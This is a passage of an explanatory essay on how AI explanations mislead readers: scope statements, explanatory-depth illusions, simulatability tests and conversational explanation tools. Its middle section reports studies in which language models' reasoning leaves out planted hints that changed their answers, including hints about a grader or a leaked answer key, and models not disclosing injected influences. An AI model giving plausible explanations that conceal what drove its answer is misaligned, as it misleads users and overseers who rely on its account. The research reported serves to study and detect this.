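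On the answerable questions about ICE curves, the full Navigator improved accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone.

The overall figures for feature importance don't quite match the separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, 67.6% and 28.7% should average 44.3%, not 49.3%, and the full Navigator's figures should average 71.6%, not 76.0%. The total gain is about 27 points either way, but stating the scope accounts for about 17 of those points in the separate figures and only 12 in the overall ones, so it is unclear how much each part of the system contributed.

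Most of the gain was on the unanswerable questions. People also did better on the answerable ones, which they would not have done by choosing "cannot tell" every time. They seem to have learned to distinguish the two kinds of question, but even with the full Navigator, they got about a third of the unanswerable questions wrong for feature importance and about two fifths for ICE curves.

Supplying the right explanation as well as stating the scope clearly helped more than stating the scope alone. The difference on unanswerable questions was 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves, and the two chat groups took almost the same time over the study, averaging 15.7 and 16.2 minutes. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast, which seems plausible because someone who has seen a ranking of the inputs has a clearer idea of what an ICE curve leaves out.

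It is much less clear whether the conversation itself helped, because no group read the same scope statements as fixed text. The chat groups also spent more than five minutes longer on the study than the group with only the explanation, which finished in 10.1 minutes on average. They got a page of instructions that set them the goal of identifying what the explanation can and cannot provide. The sample questions on that page were close to those in the test, such as whether the explanation covers this applicant alone or many others. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra time and from practice on questions like those in the test.

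Xuan and colleagues argue that the system should disclose limits only as they become relevant, because a full list would overload people. That may be true of a complete technical description, but a note covering the unanswerable questions in this test could be very short. For feature importance, it might read: "This chart explains this applicant's current score. It can't be used to work out whether raising a factor would help, what to change, or what matters for other applicants." Participants did get a note describing what the chart communicates, but that was evidently not enough. Nobody has shown that a note about the chart's limits would fail, and research on refutation texts, which are also fixed, gives some reason to expect that it would help.

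The online experiment also had no group whose system supplied the right explanation without stating the scope. Xuan and colleagues left it out because this had not reliably worked in the interviews, but nine people is a small sample on which to base that decision. Testing it would be useful because *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes something similar. It suggests pairing an explanation with a second one that adds new information at a different level of detail, while sharing enough context for people to combine the two. The dashboard interviews suggest that people may not combine them correctly without help.

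The ten questions tested whether people understood the explanation. Participants did not have to predict the model's score for a new applicant, so the experiment does not show whether the Navigator improves people's mental models of the AI.

### Why readers do not notice the gap

Readers may not look for or ask about what an explanation leaves out because they overestimate how well they understand how something works, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, worked. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings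 fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the whole works. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include. They also rarely practise giving explanations. The second and third causes apply particularly well to an importance list. Our applicant can name every input, and the contributions add up exactly to the gap between her score and the baseline, so the list looks complete.

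People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that someone who knows how to operate a device can mistake this for knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a reader who can follow an importance chart may conclude that she understands the model.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether the illusion also occurs with AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Colours showed how much each value had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP, a widely used method for calculating feature importance. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised. They rated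 their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a simulation test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

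In the simulation test, the supervised group got 2.85 of 8 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. People had therefore learned little they could use, and the online group didn't lower their ratings until they saw their results.

The supervised group's drop after writing most closely matches Rozenblit and Keil's finding, because nobody had told those participants that they were wrong. The online group also wrote explanations but spent less time on them, and their ratings barely changed. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to themselves corrects people's illusion only if they make the effort. The later drop is less surprising, since most people would lower their rating after learning they got fewer than three of eight questions right.

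The explanations may have caused only a small part of the overconfidence, and may instead have failed to correct an illusion that people already had. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and the explanations raised this by 0.42 points. Chromik and colleagues didn't test people's actual understanding at that stage, so some of that increase may have been justified.

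Interactive explanations can produce the illusion too. Chromik and colleagues' participants could load new sets of loan requests and make what-if queries by entering an invented request to see its predicted risk. Six people in the supervised group thought aloud while they worked, and they often used what-if queries to investigate unusual cases. They still over- or underestimated how much the inputs affected one another. Some assumed that each input pushed the prediction in one direction throughout its range, as a reader of our loan-count example might, and called the AI illogical when they found an exception. They could use what-if queries to test such assumptions, but only once they realised they were making them.

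Technical training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed and questioned 11 data scientists as they used explanation tools to look for common problems with machine-learned models, and surveyed another 197. One tool was the SHAP software package, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, much as our bank does with the number of loans. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even these professionals took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model. Xuan and colleagues describe what the study found as widespread misuse.

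Some software even encourages people to draw conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions. In *Summarize with Caution* (2022), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out that these explanations are not designed to give an overall view of a model, but that many common tools produce one from them anyway. The tools average the sizes of each input's contributions and ignore whether they are positive or negative. Our applicants with one loan and seven loans would both count as 8 in that average. A data scientist looking at the resulting bar could tell that the number of loans affects the model's predictions, but not that the bank penalises some people for having too few and others for having too many.

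Experience may still change how people approach these tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity motivated the novices, while efficiency and caution motivated the experts. Caution should help people avoid conclusions an explanation does not support, if it leads them to ask how the software produced a chart before they rely on it.

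## When a language model explains its own answers

Software calculated the contributions in our loan applicant's importance list from the model itself, so they are true of the model even if a reader misinterprets them. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead write reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. It produces these the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe what produced the answer.

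Researchers distinguish between a chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before answering, and a post-hoc explanation, in which it justifies an answer it has already given. The chain of thought looks more trustworthy because the steps come early enough to affect the answer, and sometimes they do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that the written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

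### A sensible reason that leaves out the real one

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application as text. A branch manager adds a note to one application saying "I'd probably turn this one down." The model declines the loan and explains that the applicant's debts are 32% of her income and she missed a payment. When the bank runs the same application without the note, the model approves it.

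The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it correct and sensible. The facts are right, and a loan officer would accept the reasons. But it is not faithful, because it leaves out something that changed the decision. Nobody could find what is missing by reading the explanation more carefully, and the omission may not leave a flaw in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could act as a subtle bias that builds up over many steps without appearing in any of them.

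Turpin and colleagues used the same method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these features systematically changed the models' answers, although the written reasoning never mentioned them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They inserted six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

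Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these 10,276 cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot.

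| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the closest to our branch manager's note. In almost half of the cases where the professor's opinion changed the answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge it.

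These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they aren't good evidence that models have improved. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Anthropic measured 39% for nominally the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. When he replaced Claude as the judge with a keyword search, backed up by a panel of three other language models, the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. He had no human labels to show which judge was right. Under either method, every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer.

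Readers may also see less than the judges did, because many chatbots show only the final answer and hide or shorten the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally, but it may also be because final answers are short and stick to the subject of the question. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of these influences. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) sorted 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and in 11.8% of them neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

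Even a perfect score on this test would not show that an explanation is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model whose reasoning usually mentions hints may still leave out other important factors, or include steps that had no effect on the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method will score 100% if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and a second model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. But that score would cover only the hints that researchers inserted.

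### Testing an explanation by the answers it predicts

Researchers can avoid having to guess the hidden influence by running a simulation test on the explanation. If it describes how the model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. They measured it in four steps:

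1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models, including the first one, write related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the first model would answer each one, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the related questions to the first model and compare its real answers with the reader's inferences.

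Precision is the share of the reader's inferences that match the real answers. Questions that the reader couldn't infer don't count.

Suppose the bank's language model declines an applicant and explains that debts above 30% of income are too high. The reader gets ten related applications. Six have debts above 30%, so she infers that the model will decline all six. She can't infer anything about the other four, because applicants with lower debts could still be declined for another reason. The model declines five of the six and approves the last, who earns £90,000, so the precision of her inferences is five out of six, or 83%.

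In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation was factually correct and well argued, but it gave readers the wrong mental model of GPT-4.

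On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, with people making the inferences, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise overall than post-hoc explanations. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations, so noisy ratings can't explain the lack of a relationship. Hase and Bansal had found something similar with students' ratings of older kinds of explanation. Developers often train language models on human approval, so this training could make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

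A precision of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the test had no baseline in which readers predicted the model's answers without its explanation. Chen and colleagues did check that the content of explanations matters. When they forced a model to explain an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead readers, but it doesn't show that an ordinary one helps them.

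The test is also harder to run when the output is longer than a yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends it to tasks such as summarising news. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of a report on the Paris Olympics opening will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

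### Explanations that help other models more than people

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets and involved tasks such as predicting from a short description whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. Each related case differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the related case, first without the explanation and then with it.

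Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have closed 6 points of the 20-point gap to perfect accuracy, or 30%. In the experiment, every model's explanations raised accuracy. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and closed 11% to 37% of the gap. On average, explanations closed 43% of the gap for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

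Any sensible explanation might have helped, even one that didn't describe the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gap closed by its own explanations | Gap closed by another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
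| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations helped predictors significantly more than an outside model's in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but the advantage is small. The outside model had no access to how the original model reached its answer, yet its explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit probably came from a reasonable account of how to approach that kind of question, which different language models tend to share. Such an account is useful for prediction, but it is a weaker kind of success than the word "faithfulness" suggests.

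Some explanations were also badly wrong. For 5% to 15% of all explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

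Self-explanations may help people much less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance or to considering each question a second time. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

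When language models made the predictions, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Hong and Roth let these models decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched a person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of how much a human reader would learn. However, Hong and Roth's sample of 28 people was small, and they studied explanations by GPT-4, which is much older than the models in Mayne and colleagues' study.

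The volunteers' written comments suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned a government programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly applied this to a follow-up about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. Others struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. The jump in confidence suggests that volunteers could not easily tell when an explanation had helped them and when it had not, which affects whether people come to rely on wrong answers.

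### Checking a model's mathematics in four displays

A language model's reasoning can be useful even to someone who learns nothing about the model, because a reader can check it for mistakes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better display makes this easier. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two US universities, after excluding four who answered unusually fast or slowly. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a planted error of a different type, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Students judged whether each solution was right and identified the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

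Students saw the solutions in one of four displays. The first was ordinary text, and the second broke the text into steps that students could click through. The third showed the solution as lines of simple code with playback controls, and the fourth drew it as a diagram of connected quantities. The three interactive displays also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

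| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Clickable steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive displays than with text, on both measures of accuracy, and the three did not differ significantly from one another in correct judgements. No two displays differed significantly in time. Students also rated the interactive displays above text. They were most satisfied with the diagram, found the code most engaging, and most often wanted to study mathematics with the clickable steps.

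The figures for correct judgements are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Zhou and colleagues kept the test short to avoid tiring the students, which left room for only one correct solution. Identifying the faulty step is a better measure because it is harder to guess, and the diagram's advantage over text on that measure was 19 points. But Zhou and colleagues report identical overall test statistics and p-values for judgements, faulty steps and time. Three different measures would rarely produce identical results, so at least some of the reported statistics are probably mistakes.

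Interaction may also explain only part of the benefit. Students could move back and forth through a fixed solution, but they couldn't question it or change a number to see what happened. No group saw a printed page with the same colours, summary and diagram, which might have worked nearly as well.

The experiment measured how well people check an answer, which is different from understanding the model, as in the example of the two loan officers. A correct solution doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because the model might have taken the answer from a hint and then written valid steps leading to it. That may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but the bank's applicant wants to know what decided her case, and correct arithmetic about her debts would not reveal the manager's note.

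### Why a follow-up question may not help

People naturally ask questions when an explanation seems incomplete. According to Mayne and colleagues, one advantage of self-explanations is that people can question the model over several turns. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that dialogue could help readers build a better mental model. One difficulty in their test was that a reader and a model may have different background knowledge. A model might explain that omnivores can use chopsticks and still answer that pigs can't, because it doesn't treat pigs as omnivores. A reader who could ask about pigs might discover this.

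But the reply to a follow-up question comes from the same model and has the same weakness as the first explanation. If the applicant asks whether the manager's note affected the decision, the model may answer that it considered only her finances. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested something similar by inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning and checking whether the model would disclose that sentence's influence on its answer. One inserted sentence, for example, said that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Models generally did not disclose the influence.

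A follow-up can still be worth asking, because every reply contains claims that someone can test. If the model replies that it would have approved the loan with debts at 24% of income, the bank can change that figure and run the application again. A dialogue system can also run this test itself and base its reply on the result, as some systems in the next section do. The applicant then learns what the model does with the changed application, regardless of the reasons it gives. Because language models don't always give the same answer twice, the system may have to run each version several times before it can tell her whether the change, or the note, made a difference.

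## How two-way explanation systems work

The simplest two-way explanation system lets a person change details in an application and run the model again. More elaborate systems offer a menu of questions, accept questions in the person's own words, or keep track of what she seems to understand. More adaptive systems require less prior knowledge to use, but errors can occur at more points between the question and the answer.

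### Changing an input and running the model again

What-if controls, such as sliders, don't require the software to interpret anything, so the answer is always correct for the case the person enters.

One query can answer a question that an importance list leaves open. The applicant with one past loan and the applicant with seven couldn't tell from their −8 whether another loan would help. If each runs a query with one more loan, the first sees her score rise and the second sees his fall.

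The answer may not hold for other cases. An applicant with three loans who tries a fourth gains 2 points and might conclude that more loans are always better, but with a fifth the applicant would lose those 2 points.

People can also enter a different case from the one they have in mind. Suppose our declined applicant, who earns £34,000 and has debts worth 32% of her income, enters a salary of £46,000. Her score rises only to 52, and the bank still declines her. The ICE curve gave the same impression, that no pay rise alone would get her the loan. The software answered her query correctly, but both the query and the curve keep her debts at 32% of her income, as if she had borrowed more when her pay rose. She actually owes £10,880, which is less than 24% of the new salary. If she enters that percentage too, her score is just over 60 and the bank approves the loan.

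*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) argues that point-and-click software such as the What-If Tool still requires a lot of expertise, because users must know which analysis to run.

### Choosing from a list of questions

A menu of preset questions removes some of that burden. Developers link each question to an explanation method. When the person picks a question, the software runs the method and puts the result into a prepared sentence or chart. For our applicant, a menu might look like this:

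| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs lowered my score most? | Feature importance | Debt (−8) and missed payments (−6), compared with a typical applicant |
| How far would I have to cut my debts to get approved? | Counterfactual | From 32% to 18% of income |
| How does my score depend on income? | ICE curve | It rises from 42 at £30,000 to 52 at £40,000, then stays flat |
| What if I had missed no payments? | What-if query | The score would be 52, and the bank would still decline |

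Developers can start with questions that researchers have already compiled. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) describes a question bank that Liao and colleagues drew up after interviewing 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products. One of its questions is what kind of mistakes the system is likely to make.

A menu of questions fails when the person's question isn't on it. It can also fail when the question is listed but the method answers a slightly different one. An applicant who asks "Why was I declined?" would probably get the list of important factors, which wouldn't help her if she wanted to know what to do next.

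The software could also work out every answer in the table before she clicks on anything, and the bank could print them all on one page. The menu then only lets her choose what to read and in what order. That choice may be useful, because people who choose a question have at least thought about what they want to know. Fixed answers are also an advantage, since anyone who picks the same question about the same application gets the same reply.

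### Typing a question in ordinary words

Many people who use explanation software say they want to talk to it. Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom regularly used explanations of machine-learned models. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 17 wanted the system to decide which method to run. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, which a chat window alone would not fix. These interviews show what experienced users want, which may differ from what would help them understand a model.

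Several of the same researchers built TalkToModel, which answers typed questions about models that classify rows of a table. One of their examples uses a model that predicts diabetes:

1. The user asks what would happen to the predictions for patients older than 30 if their BMI rose by 10.
2. A language model translates the question into a formal query. The query keeps only the patients over 30, adds 10 to their BMI and asks for the predictions.
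3. Ordinary software runs the query on the data and the model.
4. The system puts the results into a prepared template. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients as they are and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.

The user then asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group". The query language has an operation that retrieves the last group the user selected in the conversation, so the system can work out which patients she means. The system replies that BMI ranks 2.86 on average among the eight inputs.

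For questions like this, TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method. It calculates five importance lists, four using LIME with different settings and one using a version of SHAP. It then makes small random changes to the inputs that each list ranks highest and picks the list whose top inputs change the prediction most. If two lists do about equally well, it picks the more stable one. This partly provides the accuracy check that the doctors and policy researchers wanted, although the best of the five lists could still be poor.

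The translation in the second step is the weakest part. To prepare the language model for a new dataset, the software fills question templates with the names of the inputs, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 practice questions with their correct queries. When the language model writes a query, the software blocks any word that would break the rules of the query language, so even a mistranslated query follows those rules. If the system mistranslates a question, the user may get a clear and accurate answer to a different question, with no error message.

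Slack and colleagues tested the translation on three tasks. They wrote 50 questions for each, paid online workers to reword them and removed poor rewordings, leaving 146 to 200 questions per task. The table shows how often the best language model they tried, T5 Large, produced exactly the right query.

| Task | Query structures seen in training | New query structures | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
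| Credit risk | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| Reoffending | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

Slack and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as high, but between 23% and 37% of its queries were marked wrong. The test is strict, because it marks a query wrong if it differs from the expected one, even when it returns the right answer. Even so, the model did much worse when a question combined operations in a way that its training examples had not, and people following their own line of thought will often ask such questions.

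The user study looks much better. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular explanation dashboard, in random order. One option was "could not determine".

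| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Trained group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Trained group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

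These large differences show that people found information faster and more reliably, not that they understood the model better. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. Participants had the software open and only had to look up the answer. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the inputs. Nobody had to predict the model's output for a new patient. The dashboard was also interactive, so the study compared two kinds of two-way explanation and cannot show whether either is better than a one-way explanation.

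Slack and colleagues report that the conversation broke down on only 6 of more than 1,000 messages, far fewer than the translation test would suggest. Participants had just seen a tutorial and were working from set questions, so they probably typed messages the system handled well. The count may also leave out cases where the system gave a clear answer to the wrong question, which are harder to spot than a breakdown.

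### Letting a language model choose the tools

Newer systems often use a general-purpose language model to work out what the user wants and choose an explanation method. *CoXQL* (2024) reports that conversational systems at the time still matched each message to one of a fixed set of requests, because developers had found this more reliable than free chat. Its dataset for training and testing such systems covers 31 kinds of request. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes a rule-based assistant and a more flexible version in which GPT-4 selects from a set of explanation methods and writes up the results. The conversational explainer in Xuan and colleagues' interviews also used a language model to select the method.

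In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and let language models write new code to answer a question. They tested their system on an AI controller that runs two pumps to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right level. An engineer might ask why the controller doesn't switch the pumps between two settings. One language model writes a controller that does this, another checks that the code matches the request, and a third suggests corrections if something goes wrong. The system then runs the new controller in a simulation and compares the results with the original's.

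An engineer can also ask what would happen if the controller behaved more conservatively. The system turns that word into a number, α, and calculates each new pump setting like this:

new setting = previous new setting + α × (original controller's setting − previous new setting)

If α is 0.3, the pumps move only 30% of the way towards the original controller's setting at each step, so they respond more gradually. That is a reasonable reading of "conservative", but if the engineer meant keeping the water further from the top of the tanks, the simulation would accurately show the effects of a different change from the one they asked about.

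In TalkToAgent, GPT-4.1 chose the expected type of explanation 97.5% of the time on 90 test questions when its instructions included a few examples. This result isn't comparable with TalkToModel's 64% to 77%, because TalkToAgent's language model only had to sort questions written by its developers into five types, whereas TalkToModel's had to turn questions reworded by other people into whole queries. Kim, Chen and colleagues judged the quality of TalkToAgent's explanations themselves, using a few examples, and didn't test whether the explanations helped users.

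Another risk is that a language model writing the reply will invent information. Slack and colleagues chose fixed templates partly to prevent this, while TalkToAgent has a language model interpret its charts in free text. *Show Me How* (2025) warns that conversational agents are prone to hallucination, meaning they produce false or irrelevant content. Even if software has calculated every number correctly, the explanation of what they mean can still be wrong. As with language models' explanations of their own answers, a reader can't tell whether it is wrong from how sensible it sounds. Showing the query and its raw result next to the reply would at least give the reader something to check it against.

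### Keeping track of what the person understands

All the systems so far wait for the person to ask. A good teacher also notices when a student has misunderstood something and decides what to explain next. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that language models should do this when they explain themselves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, define agentic interpretability by three features:

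- The model offers help without waiting for a question.
- The explanation develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model builds up a picture of what the user knows, and uses it to help her form a better picture of the model.

A model can represent the user implicitly, as when a chatbot takes into account her earlier remark that she knows nothing about gravitational waves. It can also do so explicitly, by storing a record of what she has understood and what still confuses her.

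Suppose our applicant with seven past loans asks how soon he could take out another one. A two-way system might infer that he took the −8 to mean "too few loans". It could ask him to predict his score with eight loans, then run the model and show him that the score falls by 14 points. He would learn that his assumption was wrong even though he hadn't thought to question it.

The paper argues for a research programme, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess-playing AI teaches a grandmaster a strategy no human has discovered, using puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. In another, researchers switch off parts of a language model while asking it to explain what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this could help expose a deceptive model, because its account would have to fit what the researchers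 can see inside it.

They acknowledge that the approach's main weakness is its dependence on a cooperative model. For safety-critical uses, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals, since a conversation could miss important behaviour. They also accept that models often can't explain their own behaviour accurately, and suggest that the person and the model could work out the reasons together by trying hypothetical cases. That seems right, but the evidence would then come from running those cases, and the model's information about the user would only help it choose useful ones.

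The system can also misjudge what the user understands. If it wrongly infers that our applicant understands the importance list, it may leave out the explanation he needs. With a menu, he could at least see that question listed.

### Why interaction should help

Two-way explanations probably work better, for several reasons. A person can ask what she wants to know, which the designer of a fixed explanation has to guess. She can test an assumption before she acts on it. Her questions can also reveal a misunderstanding that a person or system can then correct.

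Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together. In their account, the explainer watches for signs of understanding or confusion and adjusts the help, while the listener's reactions and questions influence what they discuss and how. If they are right, a chatbot that answers each question correctly but ignores the confusion behind it still leaves out an important part of explaining.

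Studies of human conversation give some support to two-way explanation. In experiments by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989), one person told another how to arrange a set of unusual figures while a third person listened. The listeners heard every word but could not speak, and they arranged the figures less accurately than those who could. This resembles the difference between one-way and two-way AI explanations, because both groups got the same information but only one could influence it. Part of the benefit may come from having the explanation tailored to oneself, which a fixed text written for someone else can't provide.

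Research on tutoring suggests that a tutor can also help by getting students to think, even without telling them much. In *Learning from Human Tutoring*, Chi and colleagues (2001) asked some tutors to prompt their students instead of giving explanations or feedback. These students learned about as much as those whose tutors explained freely. If the same is true of AI explanations, a system that asks the user to predict the next output might work as well as one that answers her questions, and be much easier to build.

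In both studies, the other party was a person who could hear hesitation and tell when an answer made no sense. Most of the systems above receive only a click or a typed sentence, so they get much less information from the user.

### People who don't know what to ask

People can't ask about a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. Menus help a little by showing people questions they might not have thought of. The rule-based assistant in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* offers to continue after each explanation. It can also suggest an input to explore, chosen at random from those the person considers in their own decisions. Agentic interpretability is meant to go further by working out what the person has missed.

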